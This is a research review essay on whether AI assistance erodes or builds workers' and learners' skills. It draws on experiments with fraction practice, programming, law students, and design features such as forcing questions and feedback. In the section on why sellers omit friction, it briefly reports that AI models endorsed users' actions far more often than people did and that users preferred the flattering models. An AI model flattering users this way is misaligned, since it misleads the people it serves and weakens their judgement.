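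The doctors had long experience and are the exception. If their decline was real, it may be because the system gave them nothing to learn from. A lawyer can learn from a suggested sentence that contains a better idea than their own. But a mark on the screen shows an experienced doctor a growth they would often have seen anyway, and gives them less reason to search the rest of the picture. Five cases are too few to test this explanation, and a different pair of features might fit them equally well.

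How the worker uses the suggestion probably matters as much. InFlow could insert text at the cursor, which let a junior skip most of the practice that Fourie thinks builds judgement. A junior could also write a claim, ask for an expert's view and then defend or change the claim, which involves nearly all of that practice. Autor and colleagues assigned access to the tool at random but let each lawyer decide how to use it, so their average for juniors could combine people who practised more than before with people who practised less. That mix would explain the split in the juniors' scores, although chance could also have produced it.

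Records of how each junior used InFlow would be of limited help, because juniors who ask for criticism may be more diligent and might have done well in the review anyway. Support agents had less room to differ in how they used their tool, because every suggestion was short, the agent had to decide on it at once, and the customer's next message followed within moments.

The same reasoning would explain why juniors can learn the least from a tool even though it improves their work the most. A beginner's draft improves more because it has more gaps for the tool to fill, but the beginner learns from this only if they notice what the tool has added and why. A senior lawyer notices because the addition differs from what they would have written. This agrees with Autor's remark about mental models, and it suggests that juniors could be helped by anything that shows them what the tool added and why,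 including a supervisor who goes through the draft with them.

### What a decisive study would need

Three months is too short to test the erosion argument, which concerns years. In the invented example based on Fourie's model, the adviser's judgement falls by only about 1 point in the first three months. If the standard deviation among advisers is 10 points, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. After five years the gap is about 16 points, and fewer than ten people in each group would be enough, provided that they stay in the trial.

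Keeping participants in such a study would be difficult. A third of the patent lawyers dropped out within about a hundred days, and a firm is unlikely to forbid half its staff to use drafting tools until 2031. Those without the tool could also use one on their phones.

A firm could get round this by deliberately creating outages like those the support agents had. Everyone would have the tool, but on one randomly chosen day a month the firm would switch it off for a randomly chosen part of the staff. It could then regularly collect each person's unaided work on real tasks, for as long as it liked, and see whether the gap between days with and without the tool was growing. A growing gap could also mean that the tool had improved, so the firm would have to judge the unaided work by a fixed standard and compare heavy users with light ones. To be sure that heavy use caused any decline, it would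 also need to randomly assign how much each person used the tool.

Researchers would need many more beginners to settle the question about them. Detecting a gain of 0.45 SD among juniors would require about 78 to finish in each group, compared with 17 and 7 in the patent trial. Showing that juniors gain 0.45 SD less than seniors would require about 155 people to finish in each of four groups, or 620 in all. If a third dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 900 lawyers.

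The tests would have to cover more than finding errors. A patent lawyer also has to write claims, and needs opportunity judgement to see that an inventor's notes contain a second invention worth protecting. An adviser has to think of the client's will. Participants should do these tasks without the tool at both the start and the end, so that researchers can distinguish people whose skills declined from people who were never strong. Some of the flawed drafts should be written by people, because practice at spotting the errors an AI system tends to make may not help with a colleague's.

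Researchers should then test everyone again after a few weeks of working without the tool. Losing a skill does a firm little harm if a worker regains it after writing ten letters, but if an adviser needs two years to regain it, the loss may be as bad as a permanent one. None of the studies of workers here measured relearning, although it largely determines how much any loss matters.

Ideally, someone other than the tool's maker would fund this research and choose the tasks. One feature of Google's trial is worth keeping. Its registered plan also called for graders to compare patents the firms filed for Google before and after adopting the tool, without knowing which were which. Real filings would show whether a lawyer's skill makes a difference to the client, which an exercise with a made-up invention can't.

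An employer can test its own staff without waiting for such a study. Nordqvist suggests that an employee could review a prepared example, or explain the reasoning behind a draft, before consulting the assistant, and that firms should record the results separately from the quality of current work. The adviser's firm could do this twice a year with a letter that omits a repayment charge, and would learn within an hour how many of its reviewers still notice the omission.

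## What learners and beginners keep after working with AI

Experienced advisers can compare a draft with the hundreds of letters they have written. Trainees lack that experience, and many will now have to develop their judgement while a tool does the writing. The junior lawyers in the patent trial gained nothing on average, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion. Most other experiments on beginners have used students, or adults learning something unfamiliar. Researchers gave some participants AI for a while, took it away, and compared their unaided work with that of people who had never had it, with conflicting results.

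### Answers on request

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these on average, compared with 74% for the group that never had it.

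That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking GPT-5. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members.

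In the second experiment, 667 people first did three easy problems without AI, which the researchers used to exclude about 12% of each group. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD. The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college entrance test. People who had been given AI got 76% of the last three questions right, compared with 89% for the others.

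A session of about 13 minutes can hardly have erased the fractions most adults learned at school. One possible reason for the loss is that the people without AI had practised on all the earlier problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong. Another is that people who lost the tool stopped trying. They skipped more of the final problems than those who had worked without AI (20% against 11% in the first experiment, 10% against 7% in the second and 8% against 1% in the third), although they knew that a wrong answer carried no penalty. The difference in the second experiment could be chance. In all three, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in correct answers, so a good part of the loss may have come from people trying less rather than losing skill.

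The loss was concentrated among people who had asked AI for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly done this, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Another 27% had asked for hints or clarification and solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

These results don't show that asking for hints protects people, because the groups may have differed from the start. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89% of the problems, while the group without AI solved 77%. Their session was almost identical to that group's, so their lead must mostly come from differences between the people; perhaps they were more comfortable with fractions. That 12-point lead is as large as the deficit of the people who asked for answers. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but three problems are too few to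 measure ability well.

### A new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested something closer to office work. The study recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The programmers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance.

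This experiment comes closest of these to testing the skills used in the review step. Shen and Tamkin's quiz left out writing code and asked people to find errors, read code and explain the library's concepts, because people need those skills to supervise AI-written code. The gap between the groups was largest for finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them how.

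Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. Those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So general experience didn't protect people who were new to the library, whereas the senior lawyers in the patent trial were working on a kind of document they already knew well. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) similarly notes that doctors may have practised for decades and still lack a mental picture of one unusual condition. Likewise, an adviser with twenty years in mortgages could be a beginner at trusts.

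Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI into six patterns of use. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code and averaged about 33% on the quiz. Four of them, who kept asking it to fix or check things, had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest. The other twelve asked for explanations, either alongside the code or instead of it, and averaged about 69%, slightly above the programmers without AI. Seven of these asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They finished in 22 minutes on average, about three minutes faster than the programmers without AI.

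The programmers chose these patterns themselves, and more skilled ones may have asked better questions. Only two to seven people followed each pattern. The main result is also less precise than it looks, because an experiment with 26 people in each group has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 SD or larger. When small experiments do find a significant difference, they tend to exaggerate it. A pilot with 20 people found a gap of 1.7 SD, more than twice the final one.

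### Maths practice in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a study of nearly 1,000 pupils. They came from about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school and had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with the same underlying model instructed to give hints and not answers, and the rest without AI.

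During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, so a pupil who would have scored 60 scored about 50. Bastani and colleagues say that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

The pupils with the hint-giving tutor matched those who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The hints avoided most or all of the harm and more than doubled what pupils could do in practice, but they did not improve what pupils could do by themselves. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought these pupils were far ahead, and a partner in the patent trial might have thought the same of the juniors.

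### An essay on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. The others could use only search engines, websites and the library. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later they took a second test and wrote an essay on a different question, again without help.

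Students with access to AI scored 63% on the first test and 55% on the second, compared with 56% and 50% for those without it. Each gain is about 0.27 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Their second essays were clearer and kept closer to the question, though the improvement in overall quality was too uncertain to rely on.

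Cheating may explain a little of this. About 17% of the students with access broke the rules on the first test, compared with 5% of those without. When Contractor and Reyes left out the rule-breakers in the preprint of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the gain on that test was 0.15 to 0.27 SD, depending on how they identified them. The gain was just as large on a separate test a week later.

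A language model read the students' chat logs and classified 49% of the AI users as using AI mainly for explanations and 32% as using it mainly to do the work. Those who had AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had access, by 0.54 SD, but no better ones a week later. Those who used it for explanations kept a gain of 0.29 SD on the second test, compared with 0.19 SD for the other group. With only a few dozen students in each group, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and these students, too, had chosen how to use the tool. Students in the bottom quarter by college grades gained only about 0.05 SD from access, while the rest gained between 0.19 and 0.29 SD.

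In a smaller but much more debated study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. They reported weaker connections between brain areas among the ChatGPT users, who were also worse at quoting their own essays. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 people. Only 18 came back for the last session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and the paper gives contradictory results for that session. Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker connections needn't mean less thinking. The study is therefore poor evidence that using ChatGPT either helps or harms learning.

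### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | What the tool could supply | What people were told | Unaided result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | The answer to each problem | Do your best; pay doesn't depend on the answers | 0.20 SD worse at once |
| Shen and Tamkin | Complete, working code | Work as fast as you can; a quiz will follow | 0.74 SD worse at once |
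| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Answers to the practice problems | Practise in class | 17% worse in the exam |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | Hints | Practise in class | About the same |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or a draft essay | Study as you would for a college assignment; correct answers can win prizes | 0.27 SD better at once and after a week |

The patterns within each experiment fit the idea that people learn when they ask AI to explain and don't when they ask it for the result. But this can't fully explain the findings, because students who had AI do their essay work still scored no lower on the tests than students without AI, and if anything a little higher.

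This explanation probably understates how much the tasks matter. With fractions, the tool did what the final problems required, so every answer it gave was a lost chance to practise. In the essay experiment, the tool could do the writing, but the test was about the topic. Students with access spent 12% less of their time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. A trainee adviser could benefit in the same way if the tool wrote the letter and the trainee used the time to read the mortgage contract, though this wouldn't help the trainee learn to write letters.

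Time and instructions also differed. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, so those with access had no reason to use it to finish early. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to hurry, and many worked as people do under a deadline. Contractor and Reyes warn that students often use AI to save time on ordinary coursework, in which case they might learn more per minute but less overall. Most offices are probably more like the programmers' experiment than the essay one in this respect.

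The delay before the test doesn't explain why the results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with either an unrestricted chatbot or traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

These comparisons are all between experiments that differ in several ways at once. Nobody randomly assigned people within one experiment to work on fractions or essays, or to hurry or take their time. Fan sorts the trials by what the researchers did randomise. Liu, Shen, Contractor and their colleagues randomised access to AI, and Bastani and colleagues also randomised the design of the tool. None of the trials Fan reviews randomised how people used AI. The evidence is therefore good that access can help or harm, and reasonably good that a tool's design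 matters, but much weaker that a person who switches from asking for answers to asking for explanations will learn more.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to randomising use by charging for help. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. During the middle part of the session, some could buy the position of one object at a time, at a low or a high price in points. Those facing the low price bought help about twice as often. Between the first and last parts, where no help was available, people who never had access to AI improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, those facing the high price by 1.66 and those facing the low price by 1.32. This order would be expected if lower-priced help displaces practice, but the differences could be due to chance. People who worked longer before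 asking for help improved more, and after accounting for this, the number of times they asked made no difference.

Contractor and Reyes set their results beside 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and estimated that AI improved learning by 0.18 SD on average. Negative effects often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner. The 13 don't include the experiments by Liu and colleagues or by Shen and Tamkin, which would lower the average.

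### From one session to a career

Never-skilling would happen over years of training, but Liu's, Shen's, Wu's and Contractor's experiments each gave people AI for under an hour. The evidence on longer periods is observational. Fan reports on a working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", in which Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. FutureEd cautions that no single study settles the matter.

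*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. Those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except among people linked to the teams for two elite contests that forbid AI. This exception may exist because strong programmers use AI differently, or because the contests select people who learned properly. The researchers also had to infer AI use from patterns in the records.

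Junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) gave a similar account. Most said that learning through AI was faster but shallower, and one sometimes felt that their good results depended on the tool. In all but one of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which library to choose, but they still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and system design.

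That could be good news, because the remaining questions call for judgement, and seniors might now spend more time teaching it. But juniors may need to struggle with the small questions before they know which large ones to ask. An adviser who has never worked out a repayment charge might not think to ask a senior when the charge is worth paying. Interviews with a handful of people can't show which effect is larger.

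The tasks also differ greatly from an adviser's. A fractions problem has one right answer, and nobody in these experiments had to decide what a client should do or notice that a piece of work was worth starting. The experiments therefore barely tested payoff judgement or opportunity judgement. The quiz on finding errors and the unaided essays came closest to testing them. People could conceivably get worse at sums while learning to make better decisions, or the reverse.

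The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when the tool is wrong. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solutions, Wu and colleagues simulated an assistant that never made a mistake, and GPT-4o could write correct code for both of Shen and Tamkin's tasks. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes never-skilling from "mis-skilling", learning something false by accepting a wrong output. The trainee who left the 10% repayment limit in the letter might come to believe that the limit applied to every lender. Beginners seem most at risk because they have the least knowledge to check a draft against.

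Lastly, people who have just lost an AI tool may do badly for temporary reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. They tested people within minutes of removing the AI, paid them the same however well they did, and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Riva and colleagues also note that a drop in performance right after the AI is removed may reflect motivation or the change in conditions. A trainee whose tool is down for a day still has to answer the client, and would probably try harder than a study participant paid $3.40 to do fractions.

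### Assigning beginners to ways of working

To help separate effort from skill, Liu and colleagues could repeat their second experiment and pay a random half of each group for every correct answer on the last few problems. If the gap between the groups disappeared among the people who were paid, that would suggest lost effort, and if it remained, that would suggest missing practice.

Researchers would have to assign people to different ways of working with AI to find out which ones build judgement. Fan proposes varying whether AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the learner's own attempt, and linking records of what each person did, with their consent, to later tests without AI. The records are needed because a person can read hints passively or question a finished answer closely, so the version of the tool doesn't determine how much they think. Researchers could also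 tell half of each group to finish quickly and half to learn as much as they can, which would show how much of the conflict comes from the instructions.

Such a study would need nearly 2,000 people to compare Fan's four kinds of help with no AI, because detecting a difference of 0.20 SD between two groups takes about 390 people in each. It would need more if some dropped out. Schools can provide that many. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee's Hamilton County, who took a delayed test a week later. No single advice firm has that many trainees, but a profession that licenses its members might. If trainees across many firms received different versions of a drafting tool at random, the licensing exam could serve as the unaided test. It would need to include cases in which a candidate had to decide what a client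 should do and find the mistake in somebody else's letter.

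## Whether the timing and design of the help keep people thinking

In most of the experiments on beginners, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. Other researchers have fixed the order of the work or changed the tool, and compared the results. If such changes help, an employer or a developer could keep people using their judgement without taking the tool away.

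### Reading with AI, then reasoning without it

In April 2026 four professors at the University of Minnesota Law School, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, published an experiment with about 100 second- and third-year students. The students played law firm associates whose partner had sent them five sources on an unfamiliar subject, legal restrictions on personal property.

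Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks. Students first had up to 75 minutes to combine the sources into a memo stating the legal rule, and a randomly chosen half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. They then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without their notes, and up to an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's case. Nobody had AI for either of these tasks. Finally, students had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and all of them had access to AI.

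According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students with AI did 50% to 70% better on the first memo and finished it sooner. Once the AI was gone, they also wrote better client memos than the students who had read the sources unaided. The professors had predicted that the AI group would do worse at this stage because those students wouldn't have absorbed the sources.

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that this lead disappears after allowing for the quality of the first memo, and concludes that AI gave students a better understanding of the rule, which they kept. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI had better notes. Similarly, an adviser who takes an AI-written summary of trust law into a meeting may give better advice without having learned much about trusts. The multiple-choice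 questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them without notes, and from those the professors concluded only that AI had done no harm.

The professors also told the students to use AI carefully, by uploading the sources, asking for a synthesis, checking it against the sources and asking follow-up questions about anything unclear. Schwarcz accepts that a different set-up might have produced the loss the professors had predicted, and that three hours of work can't show what years of reliance would do.

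The final revision went less well. Weak memos tended to improve, but some strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to the AI, which made precise sentences vaguer. Writers have trouble noticing this because they already know what they meant. Model quality may matter too, since in Schwarcz's earlier experiments GPT-4 hurt the strongest participants while later systems helped everyone.

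Some of this pattern may also be a statistical effect. A memo that earned a high mark partly by luck will tend to earn a lower one next time, and weak memos would appear to improve for the same reason. If two marks for the same memo had a correlation of 0.7, memos one standard deviation above average on the first marking would average only 0.7 standard deviations above on the second, even without any revision. Every student revised with AI, so the professors had no unaided revisions to compare.

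### Writing first or editing first

An adviser can write a letter and have the tool improve it, or have the tool write the letter and then edit it, and each order has its own risk. Students in the Minnesota revision wrote first, whereas in the ordinary review cycle the tool writes the first draft.

Someone who hands over a finished draft may get back a different argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI models shifted the meaning of people's essays even when asked only to correct the grammar, and frequently changed the writer's conclusion. For example, if an adviser writes that a client should pay off the mortgage unless they will need the savings within two years, the tool might return a smoother sentence without the condition. Marking every change would help if the adviser checked the marks.

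Someone who starts from an AI draft may change too little. In the experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who didn't know who had written a scientific abstract made smaller edits to AI-written ones than to human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average. The AI abstracts may have needed less editing. But in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. With the better of two kinds of AI draft, they took less than half as long, yet they could still miss subtle errors or stick to the draft's wording.

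Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested the timing of AI help. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had either ten or thirty minutes for the task. Within each time limit, they were randomly assigned to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time, or not at all. The chatbot could answer questions about the documents.

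With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources, and the average score was 3.80 with early access, 3.49 with constant access and 2.75 with none. With thirty minutes, people who had started on their own tended to write better essays. The extra twenty minutes improved their essays a great deal, but hardly helped people who had used the chatbot from the start. With thirty minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Essays written with late access made about as many arguments as the unaided ones but were less one-sided.

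An adviser with ten minutes to answer a client would therefore do well to start with the tool, but one with half an hour would do better to work out the recommendation first and then ask the tool what the letter had left out. Advisers might not discover this on their own, because the groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same.

The Minnesota students had more than an hour and used AI from the start, yet they did better afterwards. The instructions may explain the difference, since the students had to check the synthesis against the sources, while the councillors could ask the chatbot about a document without opening it. The material may matter too, since most people can understand a newspaper article unaided, but a student may need help to see how five legal sources fit together. These explanations are guesses, because no experiment has varied the instructions and the difficulty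 together.

The stage at which a person contributes seems to matter as well. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had short stories written in six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did every step, AI did every step, or people took one role and AI did the rest. Ordinary readers rated the stories made entirely by AI as more creative than those made entirely by people, but the AI stories were more alike.

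Adding a person to the AI chain made the stories more varied, mainly when the person wrote the plan or made the final revisions. People who only wrote the draft or reviewed it made much less difference. Human revision also lowered the creativity scores, while human planning didn't. The experiment had only about 24 complete chains for each arrangement, and results for short stories may not apply to client letters. Still, the result fits Fourie's view that framing is the part of a piece worth keeping, and it is discouraging for the usual arrangement at work, in which AI drafts and a person reviews.

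### Making people stop before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and reason before they can go on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In a drafting tool, it might be a question the adviser has to answer before the "accept" button works. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its advice did.

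Ghosh and colleagues compared two such questions in their experiment, in which each participant reviewed AI plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps). One group had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

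One step in the adviser's plan for forty letters was to work out each client's new payment. By asking what that step assumes, the adviser could notice that it treats every client as keeping the mortgage, and that nobody has considered repayment charges. The adviser would learn nothing new from asking what would happen if the step failed, having already known that the letters would contain wrong payments.

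People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered failures accepted it most often, a difference of at most about 19 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about a plan should target its assumptions, but their evidence that any question is better than none is weak. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group that clicked "Proceed". Their main test also treated each person's three judgements of faulty plans as if they came from three people. A further analysis that allowed for this gave contradictory results on accuracy, with the assumptions group doing worse than the group without questions.

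Answering both questions didn't help either. That group's overreliance fell between that of the other two groups, and its members found the questions more mentally demanding than the assumptions group found theirs. One reason may be that the questions overlapped. In interviews with 12 other people, many treated the what-if question as another way to check the plan's logic, so answering both would add work but check much the same thing. People still rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone. A company that chose its safeguards by user ratings would have picked the more demanding version, with no evidence that it caught more errors.

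The participants answered these questions for about an hour. An adviser who saw the same question on every letter might soon learn to pick any plausible answer, and the experiment can't show how quickly that would happen.

### Showing people how much they hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) told people how they were using the AI, without changing its abilities. Their 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then did six more without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request.

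After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time. Others earned points for relying on it less. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked for guidance or nothing, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the whole answer. The points weren't worth money. Another group got both the messages and the points.

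| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not possible | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Together, the two groups that got feedback scored roughly 65% on the test, compared with 60% for the two groups that had AI without feedback. Maier and colleagues consider this a success, though the range of plausible effects just includes zero.

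The study didn't show that feedback made people do better than those who had practised without AI. The group with feedback alone scored two points higher than the no-AI group, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points. Detecting so small a gain reliably would take nearly 4,000 people in each group. Maier and colleagues also didn't establish that practising with AI alone did any harm, since the three-point gap between that group and the no-AI group could easily be chance. The safest reading is that feedback made AI practice about as good as practice without AI. Hint-giving tutors in the Turkish school had much the same effect.

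The assistant's default behaviour may have mattered as much as the feedback. Fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most participants with AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly was enough to discourage people, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

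Feedback mostly made people less likely to keep asking for answers. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it, but those who had asked for one answer also asked for the next 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it. The points instead led people to use the assistant less overall, without a clear drop in requests for full answers, and the test scores didn't improve.

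After each letter, the adviser's trainees might see a similar message, such as "The tool chose the recommendation, you changed two words, and you haven't yet explained a repayment charge yourself." The experiment gives some reason to try this, but nobody knows whether the feedback would improve a trainee's judgement about clients.

### Rewarding what the draft lacks

A draft influences what people write, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with opinions, so people who start from similar drafts may end up with similar texts. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether a reward could counteract this. In one experiment 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. A random half could use an AI assistant as they liked. Half of those with the assistant and half of those without it could win a bonus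 for being among the most original, and the rest could win one for meeting a standard of technical quality.

The AI's first full drafts were much alike, and many of the stories began with somebody waking up. On measures of meaning and style, the drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted, so people did a good deal to make the drafts more distinct. But the submitted texts were mostly still more alike than those by people who had written alone.

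Rewarding originality increased the variety of the AI-assisted pitches on six of seven measures. The stories also became more varied on most measures, but that difference could be due to chance. Writers rewarded for originality still used the assistant but copied less from it. In the median pitch, 67% of three-word phrases came from the AI when the reward was for originality, compared with 87% when it was for quality. The texts written for the originality reward scored slightly lower on technical quality, and they were still less varied than those of people writing alone.

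Most of the added variety seems to have come from people's own editing. Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% longer writing their requests to the AI but gained little from it. People who had used AI more also tended to copy more. Jo and Raghavan didn't assign how much people copied, so these patterns are only suggestive.

A client needs a letter that fits their circumstances, even if it isn't original. If an adviser's letters are more alike than the clients are, some of the letters have probably left something out. The firm could reward advisers for noticing what was unusual about a case, as well as for sending correct letters quickly.

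The bonus for originality changed what people wrote, while Maier and colleagues' points for using less help didn't improve what people learned. The bonus was money and depended on the finished text, so people could decide when the assistant was useful. The points were worth nothing and made every request for an answer look like a loss. The tasks differed too much to show which of these features mattered.

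### Why sellers may leave the friction out

People tend to dislike being slowed down. Ghosh and colleagues report that the features that most reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Riva and colleagues describe a study in which AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and users preferred the more flattering models and rated them as more trustworthy. A company that depends on satisfied subscribers therefore has little reason to build a tool that interrupts or contradicts them.

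Not everyone shares this dislike. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, only one preferred having no questions. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants who got feedback reported less mental effort than those who earned points. But an adviser with eight letters to finish has less patience than someone paid by the hour to take part in a study.

AI companies do offer optional modes that add some friction by emphasising guiding questions. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and a learning mode in Claude. These modes help people who have already decided to learn, but they do less for someone who only wants a letter finished. Other research that Maier and colleagues cite suggests that people may get round limits on an assistant when an unrestricted one is available.

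The employer has more reason than the user to want a tool that makes the user stop and think. In the earlier invented example, 10% of drafts contain a serious error, and each one missed leads to 600 lost minutes. Suppose the tool makes a skimming adviser answer a question that takes two minutes and helps them catch two errors in ten instead of one. This takes about 2.3 minutes of the adviser's time per letter, including the extra corrections, and saves the firm or the client six. The firm would therefore keep the question on, even though the adviser would switch it off. If only 1% of drafts contained an error, the question would save 0.6 minutes per letter, and the firm would want it off too. A firm might still keep it to preserve its advisers' skills, but that benefit is much harder to measure.

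Extra steps that firms require can also make the work worse. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. Some pairs had to meet by video, talk through a plan and have Copilot draft it from the transcript, so that people thought before Copilot wrote. Other pairs worked as they pleased. The pairs assigned the protocol produced fewer and worse documents.

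The trouble was probably practical. Of the 165 people with the protocol whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online, 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the instructions. When everyone then worked alone, those trained to treat AI as a "thought partner", which they should question and give context to, wrote better documents at the top end than those who had learned only Copilot's features. However, all the pairs with the protocol worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, many people didn't hand in a document, and an AI model that may favour longer texts graded the documents. Farach and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

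## Whether people and firms use these tools to assist or to hand work over

A tool that makes people stop and think does little good if its users would rather hand over the whole task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a series called the Economic Index that reports how much work people hand over. Its researchers use language models to classify large samples of conversations with Claude.

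### Automated and augmented conversations

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input. This covers single instructions, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then asking for a more casual version. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user and Claude work on something together.

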